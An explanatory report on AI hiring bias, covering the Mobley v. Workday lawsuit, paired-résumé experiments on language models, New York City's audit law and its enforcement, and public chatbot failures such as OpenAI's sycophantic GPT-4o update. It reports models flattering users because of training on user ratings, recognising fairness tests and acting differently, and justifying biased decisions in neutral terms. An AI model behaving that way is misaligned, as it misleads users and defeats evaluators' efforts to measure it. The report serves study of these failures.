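### One man's rejections and the suit against Workday

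Workday's software collects and processes job applications for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., PPC Land reports. Workday denies discriminating and has called the allegations false, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

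Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. That July she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, based on the number of rejections, their timing, and the allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation.

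A long run of rejections is weaker statistical evidence than it sounds. The plaintiffs cite testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and received more than 27 million job offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If each application independently had that chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,700. Of 100,000 people who each applied 100 times, about 37 would get no offers through bad luck alone.

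Applicants' actual chances also vary. Someone who applies for competitive jobs might have a 2% chance of success each time, and so a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections. People with such runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue.

The email at 1:50 a.m. is better evidence, but it suggests only that nobody read the application before it was rejected. A simple filter set by the employer, such as a requirement for a particular license, would produce the same email without any AI scoring.

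### What the May 2025 order decided

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, allowing people in a similar position to choose to join the suit. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform after late September 2020 and allegedly did not receive a recommendation. Four other applicants over 40 supported Mobley's request, stating that they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday and failed nearly every time.

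The standard for this step is deliberately low. Judge Lin explained in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the plaintiffs need only make a plausible case that they are similarly situated, and that certification only leads to a notice inviting others to join. She would examine the evidence more closely later if Workday asked her to break up the collective. Workday wanted a tougher standard immediately because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. She refused, partly because companies could then withhold important evidence until they had won the early ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, noted that courts grant preliminary certification almost routinely.

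Workday also argued that the collective had no members, because its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. Judge Lin pointed to the Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Workday had also advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" on its website. She reasoned that the software could play a part in the decision even if it could not reject anyone by itself.

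The harder issue is whether adjustable software used by thousands of employers amounts to one policy that a court can test. Judge Lin accepted that the effect might differ between employers and that some might show no discriminatory effect. But in a passage quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she wrote that such differences would not defeat the plaintiffs' initial case if they could prove a net effect statistically. The law firm Seyfarth objected, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), that most of the opinion refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The objection has force because an analyst can't calculate a rate of bias without first deciding which features, and which uses of them, to count.

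More than 15,000 people had joined the lawsuit by November 2026, but the number eligible to join is unknown. Workday had speculated that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, in which case only a tiny fraction joined. That wouldn't be evidence against the plaintiffs, because many applicants may never have received a notice or realized that Workday handled their applications. The people who joined believe that software treated them unfairly, but their claims can't be counted as confirmed cases, because the judge had not examined them individually when she allowed people to join.

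### From the collective to the proposed class

In July 2025, after the order, Judge Lin expanded the case to include applicants scored by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired in 2024. HiredScore has two AI features. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants and current employees who might suit an opening. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but the judge postponed that dispute to the later, stricter stage.

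Judge Lin also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers in January 2026, saying the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel," Law360 reported. A court examines the evidence that lawyers collect and present, so a weak showing by the plaintiffs at the next hearing could reflect their lawyers' work as well as the software's behavior.

Workday then lost several legal arguments. Earlier in 2026 Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, could bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite. Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question mid-case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. None of these rulings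 decided whether the software is biased.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when he mostly defeated Workday's second attempt to have the case dismissed. But the 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement also applied to the EEOC, which makes private lawsuits like Mobley's more important.

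On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Members of a class usually don't have to sign up, so these classes could include millions of people.

The plaintiffs' central argument is that Workday uses information about employers' existing workers to train its AI to identify desirable applicants. If a company employs mostly young white men, software trained this way could favor applicants who resemble them, even without seeing anyone's age, race or sex. Workday disputes that it trains its software this way.

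A résumé can reveal protected traits indirectly. Mobley's lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which the plaintiffs argue could have signaled his race. According to HR Dive, they also allege that the tools use information that can indicate disability, such as medical leave and gaps in employment, which often accompany conditions such as cancer and asthma. Bias could plausibly enter this way, but the availability of these signals doesn't show that the software used them.

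To make a numerical case, the plaintiffs would compare how often the software gave high ratings to members of each group. Suppose that a feature rated 30% of white applicants and 21% of equally qualified Black applicants as "strong" or "good." The ratio would be 0.70, well below the threshold of 0.90 at which Upstart's monitor began looking for a fairer model. The plaintiffs would also have to show that employers acted on the ratings, since a low rating that nobody read would not have kept anyone from getting an interview. The account by Dayton's BIN 1340, which draws on Reuters, includes no such comparison. Its figures of 356 million applications and 27 million offers indicate how many people a bias could affect, but not whether the software is biased.

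The plaintiffs have a good argument for grouping people together. No individual applicant could detect a gap between 30% and 21%, but it would be obvious in the records of a few thousand. Applicants would therefore need one another's data to prove that such a gap exists.

### Workday's filings of November 10, 2026

Workday responded on November 10, 2026, with two filings. One opposes the proposed classes, and the other asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective. The court has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments, which appear in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

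Workday argues that it is a software vendor and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, a finding about one feature at one employer might reveal little about other features or employers.

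To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday contends that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that this happened. This is a serious argument because applying through a Workday website does not mean that its AI examined the application. But applicants could not collect this evidence themselves because they could not see an employer's settings, so the plaintiffs have had to obtain it from Workday and its customers through the court.

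Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data exchanged before trial contains no ages. This is a serious gap in an age discrimination case, but it doesn't show that older and younger applicants did equally well. Many American employers invite applicants to state their race and sex for government reporting, but few ask for age. An analyst could estimate age from graduation dates, though many older applicants leave these off. Members of the collective could supply their birth dates, but they are all 40 or older, and the analyst would also need to know how younger applicants fared. Workday's argument does not affect whatever the expert found about race or sex.

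According to Workday, the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs must eventually show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue, and show that the practice caused it. A gap in job offers alone would not be enough, because employers' own preferences could produce one even if the software had no effect.

### Employers with the features on and off

In the plaintiffs' written statements, applicants describe what happened at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that the outcomes were the same in both groups, with applicants either rejected or hearing nothing back.

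The employers without the features serve as a control group, because any failed applications there must have other causes. The same people applied to both groups of employers, with the same ages and much the same résumés. If the features were the main reason for the rejections, the applicants should have done noticeably better where the features were off.

The numbers also undermine the inference from Mobley's original complaint. Only about 18% of the employers in this comparison had turned on a disputed feature. If that share is typical of the places where the plaintiffs applied, most of their rejections did not involve these features, even if the pattern looked suspicious to them.

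The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the features are harmless. People joined the suit because employers had kept rejecting them, so their statements would mostly describe rejections, with the features on or off, even if the features made rejection more likely. Applicants who were rejected where a feature was on but hired where it was off would provide evidence of an effect, but they had less reason to join.

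Offers are also too rare for such a small comparison to detect a moderate bias. Suppose the feature cuts an older applicant's chance of an offer from 2% to 1%. Someone who applied once to each of the 112 employers would then have a 32% chance of getting no offers, compared with 10% if the feature had no effect. Getting no offers would therefore be only about three times as likely with the bias as without it.

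The employers also chose whether to turn the features on. Those that did may be larger or receive more applications per opening, and some that didn't may use another company's screening software. Even where a feature was on, recruiters may not have used it for the job in question.

Most importantly, Workday's comparison leaves out younger applicants. Suppose that 10% of applicants under 40 and 8% of those over 40 get interviews where the feature is off, but 10% and 4% do where it is on. Older applicants would be 80% as likely as younger ones to get an interview without the feature and only 40% as likely with it, which would be strong evidence of age bias. The comparison can't detect this pattern because it includes only people who complained, and an older applicant who never got an interview would report the same result from both kinds of employer.

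Judge Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. The motions were still pending on November 25, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). She will decide whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the software discriminates. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but each would find it harder to pay for the statistical analysis that a disparate-impact claim requires.

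### What rejected applicants cannot see

The woman who applied to iTutorGroup could run her test because the form had a field for the trait being screened and she got an answer at once. Most applicants don't know whether software scored them, what score they got, or whether anyone looked at it. They also can't see how other applicants fared, so they can't tell whether they were rejected because of a biased tool or a crowded job market.

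Litigation has made some of this information available, but not directly to applicants. Judge Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled its AI features, and HR Dive reported that the list would go to an administrator. According to Mills, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 against the hiring-software company Eightfold allege that it profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, and they rely on consumer-reporting law, which gives people rights to see and correct certain reports that employers use. They can make that claim without proving that the scores are biased.

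From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose more about automated hiring tools, including each tool's name, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. An applicant who knows which tool an employer uses will have better grounds for a complaint than Mobley had in 2023, but will still need other people's results to show a disparity.

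## Controlled tests and required audits of hiring software

To compare how hiring software treats different applicants, economists and computer scientists have given language models hundreds of thousands of fictitious résumés in which only the name signals race or sex, and measured which names do better. New York City instead required employers to publish statistics on how applicants fared with the tools they use. The experiments have produced precise results, but these conflict on which group the models favor. The city's law has led to few audits and, in its first two years, two complaints.

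### How a paired résumé test works

The method is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that they had sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, found a gap of 1.6 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with 14 language models in place of the employers. They proceeded as follows:

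1. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each posting they wrote four candidate profiles with a suitable education and work history. They made two copies of each profile and put a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively white name on the other, which gave 24,024 pairs.
3. They showed the model one profile at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word answer: "yes" to a phone interview or "no." They set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero.
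4. They subtracted the share of Black-named profiles that got a "yes" from the share of white-named profiles that did. The result is the callback gap.
5. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they looked only at the pairs in which the two copies got different answers. If names made no difference, these split pairs should favor each group about equally often.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, called back only one copy in 1,396 pairs. It was the white-named copy in 953 of them and the Black-named copy in 443. The difference of 510, divided by the total number of pairs, gives a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points. If a coin toss had decided each of the 1,396 pairs, the white-named copy would have been called back in about 698, give or take 37.

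These researchers varied only the name, so only the name can explain a consistent difference, although a name can suggest social class as well as race. New York's Apple Card analysts, by contrast, had to decide which characteristics to hold constant.

A single test can also be misleading. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both copies the same answer 94% of the time, so an applicant who applied twice, as in the iTutorGroup case, would usually have noticed nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favored Black names by 3.01 points, the largest gap in the study. But it gave the two copies different answers in 3,643 pairs and favored the white-named copy in about 1,460 of them, compared with 953 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Someone looking for screenshots of a model rejecting a Black applicant and inviting an otherwise identical white one would therefore find more of them with Llama-3.1-8B, even though it favors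 Black applicants overall.

### Which group the models favor

In a 2024 experiment, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models rank real résumés under different names, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). The results clearly favored white men. HR Dive reported that, in tests with 550 résumés, the models preferred white people's names in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%. They never favored Black men's names over white men's. These percentages show how often the models preferred a group's names, but not by how much. A model that ranked white names slightly higher every time would score 100%, so the 85% can't be compared with a callback gap of two points.

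In 2025, An, Huang, Lin and Tai published a larger experiment in the journal PNAS Nexus and summarized it in VoxDev as *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*. They created about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and asked five models to score each from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 points more and Black men 0.30 points less.

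These small differences matter for people near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. An and colleagues estimate that gaps like these could affect about 150,000 Black men in the United States. That estimate applies one model's scores at one cutoff to the whole labor force, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

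Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and found that it favored men by 1.92 points. Both experiments were far too large for chance to explain the disagreement. The teams used different résumés and different tasks, with one asking for a score and the other for a yes or no. They may also have tested different versions of the model, since OpenAI released several under that name. Whatever the reason, the claim that GPT-3.5 favors men held in only one of the two experiments.

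Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favored white names. Ten of the 12 newer models with results on gender favored women, by as much as 5.8 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suspect that developers' later training, which is partly meant to reduce bias, overcorrected at first and then improved. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates, and they suspect the same cause. This explanation is plausible, but only one of Gao's 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so the evidence for the earlier pattern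 comes from that model alone.

### How the prompt changes the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the same models with different prompts. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed very little bias. The researchers then kept the warning and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, favoring Black and female candidates in every model.

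Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white university. The models still produced racial gaps. One of the colleges was Morehouse, which appears on the résumé of Derek Mobley, the man suing Workday. The experiment supports his lawyers' argument that a college can reveal an applicant's race to software, but not the further claim that this hurts Black applicants, because the models favored them. When asked to reason before each decision, the models gave neutral-sounding justifications, so an applicant who saw the explanation for one decision would probably find nothing wrong with it.

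The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Assertive, stereotypically masculine language in the advertisement lowered women's scores, and warmer, more cooperative language partly reversed this. Phrases that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-white candidates' scores much more. The effect sizes were 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-white candidates, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. However, the researchers traced the effect mainly to labels that stated the candidate's sex or race, which few real résumés include.

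Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether models favor different groups depending on how the question is asked. An earlier experiment on charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

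The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they used a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests, and none of the comparisons met it. Black and white applicants' chances of making the shortlist differed by only 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Candidates gained 0.11 places in the ranking by being first on the list, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race.

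To test whether their method could detect bias, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the patient rankings. They recovered the large ones accurately but not the smallest, so they could have missed a slight bias. They also nearly reported a disparity that was false. After they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the Black and white names had ended up on different applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

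| Experiment | What the models had to do | Which group they favored |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan (3 models) | Rank real résumés | White and male names |
| An and colleagues (5 models) | Score résumés from 0 to 100 | Women; most models scored Black men below white men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Decide on interviews, with company details | Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues (14 models) | Decide on interviews, with a brief posting | White and male names in the 2023 model; Black and female names, or neither, in later ones |
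| Vohra and Ravikiran (5 models) | Rate, decide and rank | No group clearly |

The claim that AI hiring software is biased against Black applicants, or against men, is therefore too general to be true or false unless it specifies a model, a prompt and a task. Opposite biases don't cancel out for someone applying to one employer, because that applicant faces whatever bias the employer's particular model and instructions produce.

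### Why laboratory results don't carry over to employers

All of these researchers tested models directly with their own prompts, rather than testing systems that employers had installed. An employer's system might hide names, discard applicants without a required license before any model reads their résumés, or show recruiters a score that they ignore. Gao and colleagues gave their models the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the posting, which is less than a real screening tool would normally have. Karvonen and Marks found that adding such context could produce a large gap where there had been almost none. A laboratory result may therefore overstate or understate the bias of an installed system, or get its direction wrong.

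Models can also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names that suggested different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterward what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers then disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, and the models gave this explanation only 2% of the time. The disguised test still showed no clear racial gap, which is more convincing than the equal rankings in the first test. Vohra and Ravikiran caution against treating this result as proof that any system in actual use is fair.

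A paired test also can't detect most disparate impact. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have one. The tool would give the same score to two résumés that differ only in name, so the test would find no bias. The harm would show up only in the results of real applicants, whose employment histories also differ.

### New York City's impact ratio

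Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for statistical differences in results by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

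The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Upstart's monitor used a similar ratio for loan approvals, but its comparison group was not always the one with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in this example just meets that threshold, but Upstart's monitor would have investigated it because its own threshold was 0.90.

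Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. By contrast, Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. However, the Illinois provisions they describe do not include an annual audit that would reveal such an effect.

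Missing information can change the ratio substantially. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. The true selection rate for women would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.80, but the auditor would have no way of knowing this.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But an employer with 1,000 applicants and 20 interview slots may care only about the top 2%. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.0, even if men took 16 of the top 20 places.

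The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so software with a fixed age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup could pass. An audit would not address the age and disability claims against Workday either.

### Few employers posted audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The compliance rate for audits is about 5% only if all 391 employers were required to publish one, and nobody outside the companies knows how many were required to.

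The law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor, is the only factor, or overrules another conclusion, including a human one. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one whose recruiters relied on it more would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may use no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

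Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits, because the city kept no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, combined data in ways the reports did not explain, or relied on test data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the missing demographic data alone could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

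In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.80. Large disparities may be rare, but these are only the audits that employers chose to publish, and the share for all hiring tools in the city could be much lower. An employer with a bad result has a good reason not to post it, since publication could invite a discrimination suit that costs more than the city's fines. Voluntary publication therefore probably overrepresents good results, just as viral posts overrepresent shocking failures.

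### The Comptroller's test calls

The city mostly waited for complaints. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, its spokesperson told Columbia News Service that it had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). By the end of June 2025 it had received two, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. His staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. RiskTemplate reports that only three of 12 calls went to the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labor department and told one to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises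 Improvements* that the city's website didn't explain how to file this kind of complaint and that the hotline didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

Misrouted calls explain only a small part of why so few complaints arrived. If a quarter of complaints got through, the two that arrived would suggest about eight attempts. With only twelve test calls, the true share could be as low as about 5%, but even that would suggest only about 40 attempts in a city with millions of workers.

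The larger problem is that applicants could rarely tell they had anything to report. The law requires employers to notify applicants about these tools, so someone who receives no notice can't tell whether an employer used a tool illegally or didn't use one. Two complaints could come from 200 wronged applicants if one in 100 complained, or from 200,000 if one in 100,000 did. The city would have received almost no complaints whether employers were obeying the law or widely ignoring it, so the low number was very weak evidence of compliance. Cunningham and Witt note that the city had not checked whether its system was capturing complaints.

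### What the city's own review missed

The city carried out one review that didn't depend on complaints. It examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

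The state called the 17 problems only potential violations, and one company can have several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies with published audits, so the sample was made up of companies that had made some effort to comply. Neither review covered an employer that used a tool and posted nothing, which is the more serious violation and probably the more common one.

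The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to improve complaint handling and review audits more closely. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that state auditors had found, though it said it might review some.

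The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more complex investigations that draw on data, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The new division could ask employers for these lists, which would give the city its first count of how many employers the law covers.

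## Chatbot failures that users made public, and what developers then found

Job applicants in New York filed almost no complaints, partly because they couldn't see the software at work. Chatbot users see every answer they get and can post it within seconds. Users exposed three well-known failures this way: absurd answers at the top of Google's search results in 2024, and in 2025 a ChatGPT update that flattered people and a run of antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. Each time, the company changed its product and published a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why.

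### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to praise, agree with or validate its user too much. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users complained right away about its extravagant praise. One of them jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

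By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the complaints were right. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin," but Willison (2025) welcomed the longer account that followed on May 2 and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

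OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time.

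Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of everyone else. The users with the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

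OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery is a fault that people often like. A larger test, even on ten million users, would only have made OpenAI more certain that the new version was popular. The users who complained were instead judging whether the praise was deserved.

Their posts were also better evidence than most viral complaints because many regular users reported the same change within days of a release. Some may have been looking for a change because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the update improved the model's personality, and others probably looked for one after seeing the first posts. OpenAI's own monitoring over the weekend then supported their reports.

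OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior or personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to describe known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones. It did not publish the share of conversations in which the April version had flattered someone or encouraged a harmful impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a small share would have meant a large number of conversations.

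### Sycophancy outside the April update

Most of the complaints were about one update, but the version that OpenAI restored had the same fault to a lesser degree. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the restored version, which dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. OpenAI's post-mortem called the restored version "more balanced," which was true only compared with the version it replaced.

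Researchers have since measured sycophancy in many models. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, compares models' answers to personal questions with people's answers. Some of the questions come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues also examined collections of preferred and rejected answers that developers use in training, and found that these rewarded sycophancy. This supports OpenAI's explanation and suggests that training also pushes other developers' models toward sycophancy.

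In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) applied this benchmark to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In one test, they described each of 1,000 conflicts from both sides. If a model told each person that they were not at fault, the researchers counted the pair as sycophantic, because the model had changed its moral judgment to suit whoever was asking. They ran every test twice, once through the consumer app or website and once through the API, the interface that programmers use.

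The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with odds ratios as high as 7.56, enough to turn a rate of 30% through the API into 76% in the app. DeepSeek was an exception on the two-sided test, siding with both people in 43% of pairs on its website and 82.3% through the API. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which looked only for overt praise in OpenAI's models, had found GPT-4o somewhat worse through the API and GPT-5 about equal in both. The direction of the difference varies, but its size matters for systematic investigations. A literature review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through APIs, which most of the public never uses.

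Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A system prompt telling the models to prioritize accuracy cut Gemini's rate to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in another 110 conversations, where some validation was appropriate, the same prompt made all eight models worse and raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8%. Users who complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o may have noticed a similar trade-off.

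*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more reasons for their position than against it, with no statistically significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. A ranking of chatbots by sycophancy would be less reliable than these general findings. Klem and Peters note that one benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a set of models and another ranked it the least, because one measured agreement about facts and the other measured how gently a model treats the user.

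### Google's AI Overviews and the faked screenshots

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of ridiculous answers. One recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another answered "How many rocks should I eat?" as if it were a serious question.

Google's post-mortem, *AI Overviews*, acknowledged that its AI search summaries had wrongly advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. The rock advice came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and there was hardly anything else online about eating rocks. Google added that practically nobody had searched for that question before the screenshots spread, but the users who did had found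 a real weakness, the system's inability to recognize jokes.

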